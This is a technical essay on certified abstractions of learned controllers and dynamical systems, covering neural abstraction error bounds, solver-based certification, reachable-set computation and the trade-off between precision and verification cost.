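# Precision and verification cost in certified abstractions of learned agents

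## Abstractions, reachable sets and what a safety proof transfers

Certified abstraction is a technique from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a system can and cannot do. Engineers use it to show that a system, such as a vehicle steered by a neural network, never enters a dangerous state. They replace the detailed mathematical model of the system with a simpler one, prove a limit on how far the two can differ, and compute every state the simpler model can reach. If none of those states is dangerous, the detailed model is also safe.

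The simpler model usually has some behaviour that the original lacks, and the engineer can choose, within limits, how much extra behaviour to allow. Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023) write in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* that a simple model may be easier to analyse but gives a coarser proof, while a refined one may be hard to analyse, and that the best compromise for any given problem is unclear at the outset.

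### Systems, states and runs

A dynamical system is anything whose condition changes over time according to a rule. Its state is the list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment; for a car, these might be position, heading and speed. In discrete time the rule gives the next state from the present one. In continuous time it gives the rate of change. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, write the continuous case as

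ẋ = f(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ δ and x in a region X,

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, f the rule, and d a disturbance of size at most δ. The disturbance stands for whatever the rule leaves open, such as wind or sensor noise. It can take any value within its limit at any moment, and no probabilities attach to those values, so a proof has to cover the unluckiest sequence of disturbances along with all the others. One possible history of the system, from a starting state onwards, is a trajectory or run.

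A learned controller is a neural network trained to choose actions from observed states, either by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward) or by imitating examples. Chen and Sankaranarayanan's survey, *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the standard arrangement, in which the network reads the machine's state at fixed intervals and computes a control input. The machine runs on that input until the next reading. Once its weights are fixed, the network is a function, so the network and machine together form one dynamical system. An abstraction may replace the network, the machine or the whole loop.

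To ask whether such a system is safe, one also has to specify a set of starting states, a set of bad states, and a time horizon, which is the length of time the proof has to cover. The system is safe if no run that begins in a starting state enters a bad state within the horizon. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give reasons for accepting a finite horizon. Engineers often know that a failure will show up within a certain time if it shows up at all, and a model whose parameters drift may not stay valid forever. Unlimited horizons are also harder to handle.

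### Reachable sets

The usual way to look for bad runs is to simulate many of them, but this can miss rare behaviour. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small system with three state variables and four operating modes 5,000 times from random starting points, and only 6 runs entered one of the modes. They have also met more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations found no violation, although a more exhaustive method found one quite easily.

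Reachability analysis covers all possible runs of a system instead of a sample. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) defines the reachable set at time t as the set of all states the system can be in at t, from any starting state and under any admissible disturbance. The reachable set over a time interval is the union of the reachable sets at every time in the interval. A system is safe exactly when its reachable set over the horizon contains no bad state.

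Computing the reachable set exactly is often impossible, because for many kinds of system no algorithm can decide whether a given state is reachable. Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite a proof that this is true even for simple systems of three or more variables, in which the state space is divided into regions and the state moves at a constant velocity within each. Engineers therefore use an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state but may also contain unreachable ones. If it contains no bad states, then no bad state is reachable.

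Set propagation, a common method, represents the starting states as a geometric shape, such as a box. It applies the rule to the whole shape for a short time step, enlarges the result to cover everything that can happen during the step, and repeats until it reaches the horizon. The resulting sequence of shapes is called a flowpipe. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) notes, among other advantages, that the method can run fully automatically and resembles ordinary numerical simulation, with sets in place of points. Its weakness is that the enlargements can compound, making the shapes grow over successive steps. This is called the wrapping effect.

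Chen and Sankaranarayanan used the reachability tool Flow* to bound blood glucose over 24 hours in a mathematical model of a diabetic patient with an automated insulin pump. For one version of the pump's algorithm, the computed set stayed below 260 milligrams per decilitre, which proves that limit for the model. For another version, the analysis could not establish the limit, either because the patient's glucose might really exceed 260 or because the computed set might be too large.

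### An example with one number

A system with a single number for its state shows where this ambiguity comes from. Suppose the reference model, the detailed description that engineers want to prove something about, has the rule

next x = 0.5x + 0.1 sin(10x).

The starting states run from 0.9 to 1.0, and any state of 1.2 or more is bad. The sine term is a nuisance to analyse, so replace it with a disturbance:

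next x = 0.5x + d, with d anywhere between −ε and ε.

This is the abstraction, and ε is its error bound. The bound ε = 0.1 is correct because the sine term never exceeds 0.1 in size. After one step from the starting states, the abstraction can be anywhere from 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. After two steps its highest possible state is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and later steps bring that maximum down towards 0.2. The abstraction never gets near 1.2, so it is safe for any horizon. The reference model is safe too, because each of its runs is also a run of the abstraction.

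The bound ε = 0.8 is also correct for the same reference model, since a term that never exceeds 0.1 never exceeds 0.8, but it is very loose. The first step can now reach 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, which is bad, so the check is inconclusive. The run from 1.0 to 1.3 needs a disturbance of 0.8, which the reference model cannot produce. A violation like this, which exists only in the abstraction, is called a spurious counterexample.

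Dismissing the alarm without checking it would be wrong, though, because the rule "next x = 0.5x + 0.8" also fits within the bound of 0.8, and a system with that rule does go from 1.0 to 1.3. The same abstraction covers both the safe system and the unsafe one, so analyzing the abstraction alone cannot distinguish them.

If u is the highest reachable state at one step, the highest at the next is 0.5u + ε. Starting from 1.0, the highest reachable state after k steps is therefore 2ε + (1 − 2ε)/2ᵏ. The values below come from this formula.

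| Error bound ε | Highest state after 1 step | After 2 steps | In the long run | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | approaches 0.2 | safe for any horizon |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | stays at 1.0 | safe for any horizon |
| 0.65 | 1.15 | 1.225 | approaches 1.3 | safe for one step, inconclusive after that |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.45 | approaches 1.6 | inconclusive from the first step |

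A bound of 0.5 is five times as loose as a bound of 0.1, but both prove the same thing. With a bound of 0.65, what can be proved depends on the horizon.

### Why the proof runs one way

The general form of this argument rests on inclusion, the property that every behaviour of one system is also a behaviour of the model that stands for it. Abate and colleagues prove inclusion for what they call neural abstractions, in which the simpler model is itself a neural network N with a certified error bound ε. Their condition is that

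‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε − δ for every x in the region X,

and the abstraction is the system ẋ = N(x) + d, now with a disturbance of up to ε. The proof takes a few lines. Pick any run of the reference model. At each moment its rate of change is f(x) plus a disturbance of at most δ. The distance from f(x) to N(x) is at most ε − δ, so the distance from the actual rate of change to N(x) is at most (ε − δ) + δ = ε. The abstraction can therefore make up the whole difference with its own disturbance and follow the same run. Since this holds at every moment, every run of the reference model is a run of the abstraction.

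Any run of the reference model from a starting state into a bad state would also be a run of the abstraction, so proving that the abstraction has no such run proves the reference model safe too. A safe reference model can still have an unsafe abstraction, because the abstraction has additional runs, and some of them may reach a bad state. The guarantee covers only runs that stay inside X, the region where the error bound holds, because the definition of a run excludes all others.

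The same asymmetry appears in systems with finitely many states, where much of the theory began. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues illustrate it in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. Their abstraction merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". The property to prove is that the light always eventually turns red again, which is true of the real light. In the merged model, however, "go" can follow "go" because yellow follows green, so the model allows an endless run of red, go, go, go and so on. That run violates the property, but the real light cannot produce it. The usual response is to refine the abstraction by splitting the merged state so that the false run disappears, then check the property again.

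An abstraction can also deliberately under-approximate, removing behaviour where an over-approximation adds it. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, describes the uses of each. Any violation found in an under-approximation is real, which makes it useful in the search for bugs, but finding no violation proves nothing about the behaviour it leaves out.

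The program that computes the reachable set can also cause false alarms. Like the abstraction, it over-approximates, so its output can include a bad state that the abstraction would never reach. According to *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022), the distance between the computed set and the exact one is usually unknown, which can also produce spurious counterexamples. When a check fails, the engineer may therefore not know whether the cause is the system, the abstraction or the computation.

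### Precision and inclusion

Precision measures how few behaviours an abstraction adds to those of the reference model, while inclusion means that the abstraction contains all of the reference model's behaviours. In the example, moving from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.5 greatly reduced precision, but inclusion held throughout and the proof still worked. An engineer can give up precision to make the analysis easier until false alarms begin. Inclusion can't be relaxed in the same way, because even a single run missing from the abstraction may be one that ends in a bad state.

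An abstraction can match the reference model at every tested point and still miss an unsafe transition. In another reference model, the next state is exactly 0.5x except when x lies between 0.9502 and 0.9508, where the next state is 1.3. An engineer who tests the approximation "next x = 0.5x" at 0.900, 0.901 and so on up to 1.000 will find zero error at all 101 points. The approximation's reachable set after one step runs from 0.45 to 0.5, far from 1.2, yet a system that starts at 0.9505 goes straight to a bad state. A valid error bound would have to be about 0.825, large enough to make the check inconclusive, as it should be for an abstraction this crude.

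Only some approximation methods produce a model whose safety proof also holds for the original system. Abate and colleagues note that researchers had long used neural networks to approximate dynamical systems. A proof that the error stays below ε at every point of a continuous region, including unsampled points, turned the network into an abstraction. Chen and Sankaranarayanan observe that standard techniques for reducing the number of variables in a large model do not preserve soundness. A verification method is sound if whatever it declares safe is safe in the model it analysed. Even if a reduced model tracks the original very well, a proof that the reduced model is safe may not show that the original is safe.

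### The argument in four premises

The discussion so far has related one piece of mathematics to another. People who want a safety proof for a learned agent want to conclude that the deployed agent, running with its hardware and software in its surroundings, will not cause a certain kind of harm. Drawing that conclusion from a computed reachable set requires four premises.

1. The abstraction includes the reference model.
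2. Someone can compute the abstraction's reachable set tightly enough that the result misses the bad states.
3. The reference model includes the deployed system.
4. The bad states, together with the conditions that the proof assumes (the starting states, the limits on disturbances, the horizon), capture the harm that matters.

Premises 1 and 3 imply that every behaviour of the deployed system is a behaviour of the abstraction. Premise 2 implies that none of these behaviours enters a bad state, and premise 4 connects the bad states to actual harm.

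*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar structure for AI systems in general. It calls for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model is also required to cover all future effects relevant to safety and, where feasible, over-approximate them.

Premise 3 has long been disputed. The philosopher James Fetzer argued that because a program runs on a physical computer, no proof about the program in the abstract can guarantee what happens when the machine executes it. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that physics also applies mathematical theorems to the world, with dramatic results, and that Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary.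 Researchers in reachability analysis treat the matter as a separate task, called conformance.

The classic case for premise 4 is from 1960, when the American early-warning system mistook a moonrise for a massive missile attack (Ladkin, *Limiting Program Verification*, 1996). In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Smith asked what it would have meant to prove that system correct. A program can meet its specification perfectly even if the specification doesn't account for the moon. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, traces "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements.

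The premises also differ in whether the check reveals their failure. When the computed set is too loose, the check ends without a proof, and the engineer knows to refine the abstraction or spend more computing time. But when the error bound is false, the deployed system does something outside the reference model, or the list of bad states omits the harm that occurs, the software can still report that the system is safe.

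## Proving that a neural network stays close to the system it replaces

When a neural network replaces a set of equations, inclusion reduces to one inequality. The computational effort goes into proving that the inequality holds at every point of a continuous region, including points nobody sampled.

### The definition and its domain

Take a reference model ẋ = f(x) and a bounded region X of its states, called the domain. In the definition of Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, a network N is a neural abstraction of f with error bound ε over X if

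‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X.

The double bars denote the largest difference in any one coordinate, so in a system with three variables, N must match each of the three rates of change to within ε. As before, the abstraction is ẋ = N(x) + d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε. The inequality is Abate and colleagues' condition for a reference model with no disturbance of its own, and inclusion follows by the same argument. The argument also works in discrete time, where f gives the next state instead of a rate of change.

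A small example will serve for the rest of this section. Let the reference model be ẋ = x², with the domain running from 0 to 1, and let the network be

N(x) = 0.5 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Most of the networks discussed here consist of layers of such units. The graph of N is two straight lines, with slope 0.5 up to x = 0.5 and slope 1.5 after that. It touches the curve x² at 0, 0.5 and 1 and lies above it in between, by at most 0.0625. So N is a neural abstraction of the model with ε = 0.1, or with any other bound of at least 0.0625.

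Outside the domain the inequality can fail badly. At x = 3 the network gives 4 and the reference model gives 9. If the system starts at 0.5, the reference model follows x = 1/(2 − t), which reaches 1 at time 1 and grows without limit as t approaches 2. If an analyst kept using N + d beyond x = 1, the fastest possible run would still be just under 5 at time 2. The analyst would conclude that the state stays below 5 until then, but the reference model passes 5 at time 1.8.

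For this reason, the inclusion theorem covers only runs that stay in X. One way to remove this restriction is to check that the abstraction's reachable set stays strictly inside X for the whole horizon. If it does, the reference model also stays in X, because it would follow a run of the abstraction until the moment it left. In the example, the fastest run of the abstraction reaches 1 at about time 0.76, so proofs can extend up to that time. Tightening ε to 0.0625 raises the limit to about 0.82.

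### Training against a solver

A large enough ReLU network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes, but one still has to find that network and prove its error bound. Abate and colleagues do both in a loop, using a method called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

1. Draw a finite set of sample states from the domain and compute f at each.
2. Train N by gradient descent to reduce the squared error on the samples.
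3. Fix a bound, either a target chosen in advance or a figure somewhat above the largest error on the samples.
4. Have a solver search the whole domain for a state where the error exceeds the bound.
5. If the solver finds one, add it to the samples, with some further points near it, and go back to training. If the solver proves that none exists, stop.

Suppose the loop starts on ẋ = x² with only two samples, x = 0 and x = 1, and a target error of 0.1. The straight line N(x) = x fits both samples. The solver looks for an x with |x² − x| > 0.1 and returns, say, 0.5, where the error is 0.25. After 0.5 is added to the samples, training can produce the bent line above. The solver then searches again and proves that no violation exists.

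Unlike in ordinary machine learning, overfitting to the reference model is welcome here, because the network's only purpose is to copy f as precisely as possible (Edwards, 2024, *Formal Verification of Dynamical Models via Neural Synthesis*). Overfitting to the samples is still harmful, because the solver will find points between them where the network deviates too far from f.

The loop may never end, because the domain has infinitely many points and a new counterexample is not guaranteed to bring the network closer to passing. Edwards found that it ended reliably on the systems he tried. A tighter bound ε makes the abstraction more precise, but it is less likely to hold and usually harder to check, so the check can take longer or fail. This trade-off arises before anyone computes a reachable set.

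### What the solver does

The solver in step 4 is an SMT solver, short for satisfiability modulo theories. Such a program takes a logical formula with variables in it and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. Its simpler relatives handle variables that are only true or false, whereas an SMT solver can also handle integers and real numbers. To prove that a bound always holds, one gives the solver the opposite statement:

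there is an x in X with ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ > ε.

If no x satisfies this, the bound holds everywhere in X.

The network is the first of two things that make this question hard. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with H of them has up to 2ᴴ on-off patterns, although most never occur within a given domain. For three layers of 64 units, the limit is 2¹⁹². Within any single pattern the network is a linear function, and there are fast algorithms for answering questions about linear functions over a region with flat sides.

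The reference model removes that advantage, because f can contain squares, roots, sines and exponentials. Besides sorting through the patterns, solvers for nonlinear arithmetic typically have to cut the domain into small pieces and bound the formula on each. Abate and colleagues used the solver dReal, which accepts all these functions, and the networks in their main experiments had between 10 and 28 hidden units. They report that certification was the slowest step, and that the two main limits on their method are the difficulty of SMT solving and the number of linear pieces that the later reachability analysis can handle.

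dReal also works with a small numerical tolerance. According to Edwards, it never misses a real violation but sometimes reports a point where the formula only nearly holds. Such a false alarm can waste a round of training, or even keep the loop running on a network that is already good enough. It can't produce a false certificate. The tolerance costs time and precision and leaves inclusion intact.

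### Certifying one box at a time

Mathiesen and colleagues speed up the check by covering the domain with boxes and replacing the nonlinear function f on each box with a linear function plus a bounded remainder, so the solver doesn't have to handle f itself.

The linear function is the first-order Taylor expansion of f at the box's centre c, f(c) + J(c)(x − c), where J(c) is the matrix of f's partial derivatives at c. The remainder is the difference between f and this expansion. If the second derivatives of f are at most M in size throughout the box, the remainder at x is at most ½M times the squared distance from x to c. Adding and subtracting the largest value of this bound over the box gives two parallel linear functions that f must lie between.

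For each output of the network, the method then looks for a point in the box where the upper function exceeds N by ε or more, or where N exceeds the lower function by ε or more. If no such point exists, N is within ε of every function between the two, including f. This search involves only linear functions and ReLU units, which suits Marabou, a neural network solver based on the simplex algorithm from linear programming.

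A point that Marabou finds might be an artefact of the remainder, so the method evaluates the true f there. If the true error exceeds ε, the point is a real counterexample. If not, the method splits the box and tries again on each half, where the remainder is smaller. It also splits a box without checking the network if the remainder alone is wider than ε. It favours splits along the variable that contributes most to the Taylor error, and it treats each output separately, so a variable that enters an output in a simple way does not force splits for that output.

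With ẋ = x² and the bent-line network, the first box is the whole domain. The expansion at its centre, 0.5, is x − 0.25, with a remainder between 0 and 0.25. This range is wider than 0.1, so the method splits the box. On the left half, the expansion is 0.5x − 0.0625 and the remainder is at most 0.0625. The network is exactly 0.5x there, so it coincides with the upper function and exceeds the lower one by 0.0625. The right half works out the same way, so two boxes are enough to certify ε = 0.1.

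Linearising f in this way can only make the check harder to pass, so every certificate still holds for f itself. The method doesn't need derivatives, since any linear upper and lower bounds on f are enough.

Mathiesen and colleagues compared the method with dReal on the systems that Abate and colleagues had used. They ran both on one desktop processor with a limit of one hour. The table lists the bound that each network had to meet and the certification times in seconds. The large networks all have three layers of 64 units.

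| System (variables) | Small network: ε | Box method | dReal | Large network: ε | Box method | dReal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water tank (1) | 0.097 | 1.02 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 3.08 | 458.91 |
| Jet engine (2) | 0.039 | 9.30 | 27.18 | 0.012 | 47.01 | over 1 hour |
| Steam governor (3) | 0.105 | 12.59 | 39.37 | 0.06 | 160.03 | over 1 hour |
| Exponential (2) | 0.112 | 9.24 | 9.99 | 0.04 | 13.97 | over 1 hour |
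| Non-Lipschitz 1 (2) | 0.11 | 2.65 | 0.028 | 0.03 | 9.52 | over 1 hour |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 (2) | 0.081 | 7.75 | 4.55 | 0.02 | 40.09 | over 1 hour |

The last two systems have points where the rate of change varies infinitely steeply. Three more systems were tested only with large networks. dReal finished one of them, a one-variable oscillator, in 234.52 seconds, compared with 4.77 seconds for the box method, and timed out on the other two. Overall, dReal certified two of the nine large networks within the hour, while the box method certified all nine, taking a little over three minutes on the slowest.

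dReal was faster than Marabou on three of the small networks, by a factor of about 60 on the water tank. Mathiesen and colleagues attribute the difference to the overhead of translating each network for Marabou, which they consider an implementation issue.

Comparing the entries within each row shows how much longer a tighter bound takes to certify. On the water tank, the large network meets a bound 14 times as tight as the small network's, and certifying it takes three times as long. On the steam governor, the bound tightens by less than half and the certification time goes up almost 13-fold. The bound and the network size both change in these comparisons, but an engineer has to change both anyway, because a network with 12 units can match a curve only to a limited accuracy. I don't expect figures this uneven to yield a general ratio between precision and time.

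Some networks use smooth, curved activation functions instead of ReLU, which makes the network itself a problem for linear solvers. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) replaces each curved function with a chain of straight pieces plus a bounded error. More pieces mean a smaller error but a harder verification problem. The method fixes the total number of pieces and divides them among the units to minimize the network's worst-case error. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable load into a limited space. It is hard in general but has workable algorithms at practical sizes.

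### Compressing a learned model

In all of these tests, f was a short formula. Mathiesen and colleagues also used a neural network as the reference model. They trained a network with five layers of 1,024 units (4,205,571 parameters) on observed trajectories of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations. They then trained a smaller network, with five layers of 128 units (66,947 parameters), to copy the first. The task was to prove that the smaller network stays within ε = 0.6 of the larger one.

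A ReLU network has corners, where second derivatives don't exist, so the team could not use the Taylor remainder. They used CROWN instead, which encloses each unit between two straight lines over the range of inputs it can receive. It then carries these lines back through the layers until the whole network lies between two linear functions of its input. The rest of the procedure was the same. It finished in 89 hours and 13 minutes after processing 3,504,327 boxes, about eleven a second.

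Whether 0.6 is a tight bound depends on the scale of the system. Two of the variables range from −30 to 30 and the third from 0 to 60, so each side of the domain is 60 long. If the networks output the next state, the bound is 1% of a side. If they output rates of change, as the form of the equations suggests, the bound is at most 0.1% of the largest rates, which reach 600 in the first variable and about 1,000 in the other two. Near the system's resting points, however, the true rates are close to zero, and a disturbance of 0.6 is larger than they are. Small disturbances also grow quickly in a chaotic system, so even a bound that looks tight may support only short time horizons.

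The certificate bounds the difference between the small network and the large one, but not between the large network and the Lorenz equations, because the large network learned from samples and nobody bounded its error. If someone proved that the large network is within ε₁ of the equations, the small one would be within ε₁ + 0.6 of them, since the two errors can at worst add up. Without that bound, a proof about the small network carries over to the large network but not to the equations.

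Compression can be easier to certify when the two networks have the same structure. Quantization, a common way to shrink a network, keeps every layer and stores the weights with fewer digits. *SimCert* (2026) describes methods that analyze both networks together and bound the difference between them layer by layer, which gives tighter results because the weights are nearly equal. The Lorenz networks lack this advantage because they were trained separately and have layers of different widths. *SimCert* also notes that worst-case analysis of the two networks can inflate the output ranges considerably, and its own certificates are probabilistic.

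### Why a low average error is not a certificate

Another test in the same work, on a Koopman model, shows how far an ordinary accuracy figure can be from a proof. Koopman theory, which dates from 1931, describes a nonlinear system through a larger set of quantities that evolve linearly. In the neural version, an encoder maps the state into a higher-dimensional space, a fixed matrix moves it forward one step at a time, and a decoder maps each result back. Given a starting state, the model outputs the next 50 states at once.

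Mathiesen and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate a simple system with two variables, each between −0.5 and 0.5. Its mean squared error was 0.002 on validation data not used in training. They then tried to certify that every predicted value is within 0.1 of the true value. After 63.8 minutes, the method had found 1,955 counterexamples and certified 97.20% of the domain.

The two results do not conflict. A mean squared error of 0.002 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045, which is below 0.1. But an error above 0.1 has a square above 0.01, so up to a fifth of the values could have errors that large without raising the average above 0.002. A larger validation set would estimate the average more accurately but still would not bound the largest error. In the earlier example, a hundred evenly spaced tests all missed a narrow band of states.

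The 97.20% figure measures area, not the probability that a run is safe. The certificate covers no complete run if the dynamics take every run through the remaining 2.8%, but it is as good as a proof for the whole domain if every run of interest stays within the certified part. Some of the uncertified part may also be fine, since one bad point makes a whole box fail.

The map of certified boxes is still more useful than the single counterexample that the older method returns. Mathiesen and colleagues remark that ε could vary from box to box. If the boxes that failed kept the small bound, the abstraction would leave out some behaviours, so an engineer who cannot improve the network could prove a larger bound for those boxes. The abstraction would then include every behaviour over the whole domain, with less precision in those boxes.

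### What each extra variable costs

None of the systems above has more than three variables. Mathiesen and colleagues say their method can handle up to seven variables, and that the number of inputs is its main remaining limit. When many variables interact nonlinearly, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

This is because the Taylor remainder shrinks with the square of the box's width, so keeping it below ε requires a width roughly proportional to the square root of ε. A bound ten times as tight requires boxes about a third as wide, which multiplies their number by about 3 in a system with one variable, 32 with three variables and 1,000 with six. These figures are for the unfavourable case in which f curves in every direction everywhere. The method splits boxes only where necessary, which can greatly reduce their number.

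A six-variable system that needed cuts as fine as those in the Lorenz test along every axis would require roughly the square of that test's number of boxes, on the order of ten trillion. At eleven boxes a second, that would take more than ten thousand years. A thousand machines working on separate boxes would still need more than a decade.

The size of the network matters less than the number of input dimensions. The large Lorenz network has over four million parameters, but the check finished in under four days because the input had only three dimensions. Even a small network that reads a camera image has thousands of inputs, and covering all their combinations with boxes is infeasible. Certifying such a network requires a method that doesn't subdivide the full input space, or a certificate that covers a much smaller set of inputs.

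Certification results from 2026 mostly concern small systems. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) bounds the error of networks that estimate a system's hidden state from measurements. The bound depends on three worst-case quantities, each certified over a bounded region with α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN that tightens the bounds and splits cases. The experiments cover two oscillators, and the paper leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, still call scalability the central obstacle in the related problem of networks that control a nonlinear system. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the same difficulty for formal abstraction in general, where current algorithms either take a long time to build a small abstraction or quickly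 build one with very many states.

All these certificates also require a reference model that can be written as equations. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (November 2026) can bound a fitted model's error over an entire box because the true equations are known polynomials. With only measurements of a machine, there is no known f to enclose between linear functions, and no solver can search for the point where the model's error is largest.

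Nath, Yin and Chou (2026), in *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, work in that situation and handle much larger systems: simulated robots with 11 and 28 state dimensions, and quadcopters with 12. They fit a Koopman model to data, compute its reachable sets and widen them by a margin obtained from conformal prediction. This statistical technique measures the model's errors on runs held back from training and picks a margin large enough to cover a chosen share of them, say 95%. A new run then stays within the widened sets with about that probability, provided it comes from the same distribution as the held-back runs. A certified bound would cover every run, but here the user chooses in advance what fraction may fall outside the sets.

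## What precision costs in reachability analysis

After a solver has certified an abstraction's error bound, the analysis software still has to compute every state the abstraction can reach. How long this takes depends on the shape of the network and the size of the bound. A simpler shape requires less computation at each step but usually has a larger error bound.

Edwards and colleagues published the first measurements of this trade-off for neural abstractions in September 2023. All earlier neural abstractions had used ReLU units. Their study abstracted the same systems with three types of network and timed each stage of the work.

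### How a small error grows

Take one run of the reference model and one run of the network without its disturbance, both from the same starting state. Even at the same state, the two rules can differ by up to ε, so the runs drift apart. Once they have separated, the network also gives different rates at the two states. Its Lipschitz constant L limits this second effect: N(x) and N(y) never differ by more than L times the distance between x and y. The gap between the runs therefore grows at a rate of at most ε plus L times the present gap. Since the gap starts at zero, after a time T it is at most

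ε(eᴸᵀ − 1)/L.

With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.17 at T = 1 and 14.7 at T = 5.

Some systems reach the limit and others stay far below it. If the network's rule is ẋ = x, a constant disturbance of 0.1 produces exactly these gaps. The rule ẋ = −x also has L = 1, but its neighbouring runs converge, so the same disturbance never moves a run by more than 0.1.

Suppose a proof can tolerate a gap of 1, again with L = 1. By the formula, a bound of 0.1 is enough up to T = 2.4, a bound of 0.01 up to T = 4.6, and a bound of 0.001 up to T = 6.9. Each tenfold tightening extends the proof by roughly 2.3 time units. It also multiplies the number of boxes to certify by about 32 in a system with three variables, by the estimate in the previous section. In an unfavourable system, the number of boxes therefore rises exponentially with the length of the horizon.

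The constant L in the formula is the Lipschitz constant of the network, not of the reference model. This matters because most of the systems in the 2023 study have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, the water tank follows ẋ = 1.5 − √x, and the slope of √x is infinite at zero. The reachability tool Flow* uses derivatives of the equations, so it cannot analyse such a system directly. A ReLU or sigmoid network that replaces the system has finite slopes everywhere, but they can be large. Any function that stays within ε of √x near zero must have a slope of at least 1/(8ε) somewhere, which is 1.25 for ε = 0.1 and 12.5 for ε = 0.01. Tightening the bound on such a system therefore raises L.

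### Constant, affine and smooth abstractions

The coarsest of the three shapes uses step units, which output 1 when their input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the last hidden layer consists of step units, the network's output is constant within each of finitely many regions and jumps at their borders. For the previous section's example, ẋ = x² for x from 0 to 1, a single step unit can give N(x) = 0.25 up to x = 0.707 and 0.75 beyond it. The error is at most 0.25, and no other pair of constants does better.

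A model like this, which follows one simple rule in each region and switches rules at the borders, is a hybrid automaton. Each region and its rule form a mode. In a piecewise constant model, the state moves through each mode at a fixed velocity, apart from the disturbance. If the starting states form a shape with flat sides, so do the reachable states within the mode, which lets software compute them without following any curves. Edwards and colleagues used PHAVer, a tool that specialises in these models.

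ReLU units give a piecewise affine model, in which the rate of change in each mode is a linear function of the state plus a constant. The bent-line network for ẋ = x² has two modes, ẋ = 0.5x + d and ẋ = 1.5x − 0.5 + d. The error d is at most 0.0625 in size, a quarter of the error of the constant version with the same number of modes. Starting from 0.5, the fastest run of the constant version reaches the edge of the domain at time 0.71, after which nothing can be proved with it. The fastest run of the bent-line version reaches the edge at 0.82, and the reference model reaches it at 1.

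The runs of a piecewise affine model are curved within each mode, so the software has to advance the reachable set in small time steps. Because of the theory of linear systems, each step takes fairly little computation. The study used SpaceEx, whose algorithm groups neighbouring pieces of the flowpipe to keep their number manageable.

Before PHAVer or SpaceEx can start, a program must find which of the network's on-off patterns occur in the domain, because each of these gives a mode. Edwards describes a search that takes the units one at a time, cuts the domain along each unit's border and abandons a branch as soon as its region is empty. Another method uses an SMT solver to find a state outside the regions found so far, identifies that state's pattern, and repeats until the solver proves that no such state remains. For one system in the study, the ReLU network had 22 units and so about four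 million possible patterns, but the search found between 11 and 62 modes.

With both piecewise shapes, two neighbouring regions can each push the state towards their common border. The model may then switch modes infinitely often in a finite time, which is called Zeno behaviour. Edwards assumes that the abstractions do not behave this way but cannot rule it out. SpaceEx can enclose some cases of Zeno behaviour but not others.

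The third shape uses sigmoid units, which compute 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth S-shaped curve. The resulting model has a single mode and no borders, and is an ordinary nonlinear differential equation with terms such as 3σ(2x₁ − x₂), where σ is the sigmoid. Replacing one nonlinear equation with another can still help, because the new one has no infinite slopes or deeply nested formulas. The study analysed these models with Flow*, which encloses the reachable states at each step in a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error.

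### Counting the pieces

The advantage of affine pieces over constant ones grows as the target error shrinks. Consider a function on an interval of length 1 whose first and second derivatives are at most 1 in size, and a target error of 0.01. A constant piece of width h can be off by h/2, so each piece may be at most 0.02 wide, and the interval needs 50. A line joining the function's values at the two ends of a piece is off by at most h²/8, so each piece may be 0.28 wide, and 4 are enough. A six-dimensional grid with the same spacing along every axis needs 50⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, constant pieces, compared with 4⁶ = 4,096 affine ones.

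This rough count ignores how errors along different axes combine. If the function is a sum of six such terms, one for each variable, the errors add up, and the grid needs 300 constant or 9 affine pieces per axis, for a total of about 7 × 10¹⁴ constant or 530,000 affine pieces. Fewer may be enough in practice, because many real systems curve along only a few axes and the pieces don't have to form a grid.

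Regular partitions are the older approach. Asarin, Dang and Girard (2007), in *Hybridization methods for the analysis of nonlinear systems*, divided the state space into regions and approximated the system in each with simpler dynamics, with a guaranteed error bound. They did this because the tools of the time could handle nonlinear equations in only a few variables, while affine and piecewise constant systems had properties that allowed efficient algorithms.

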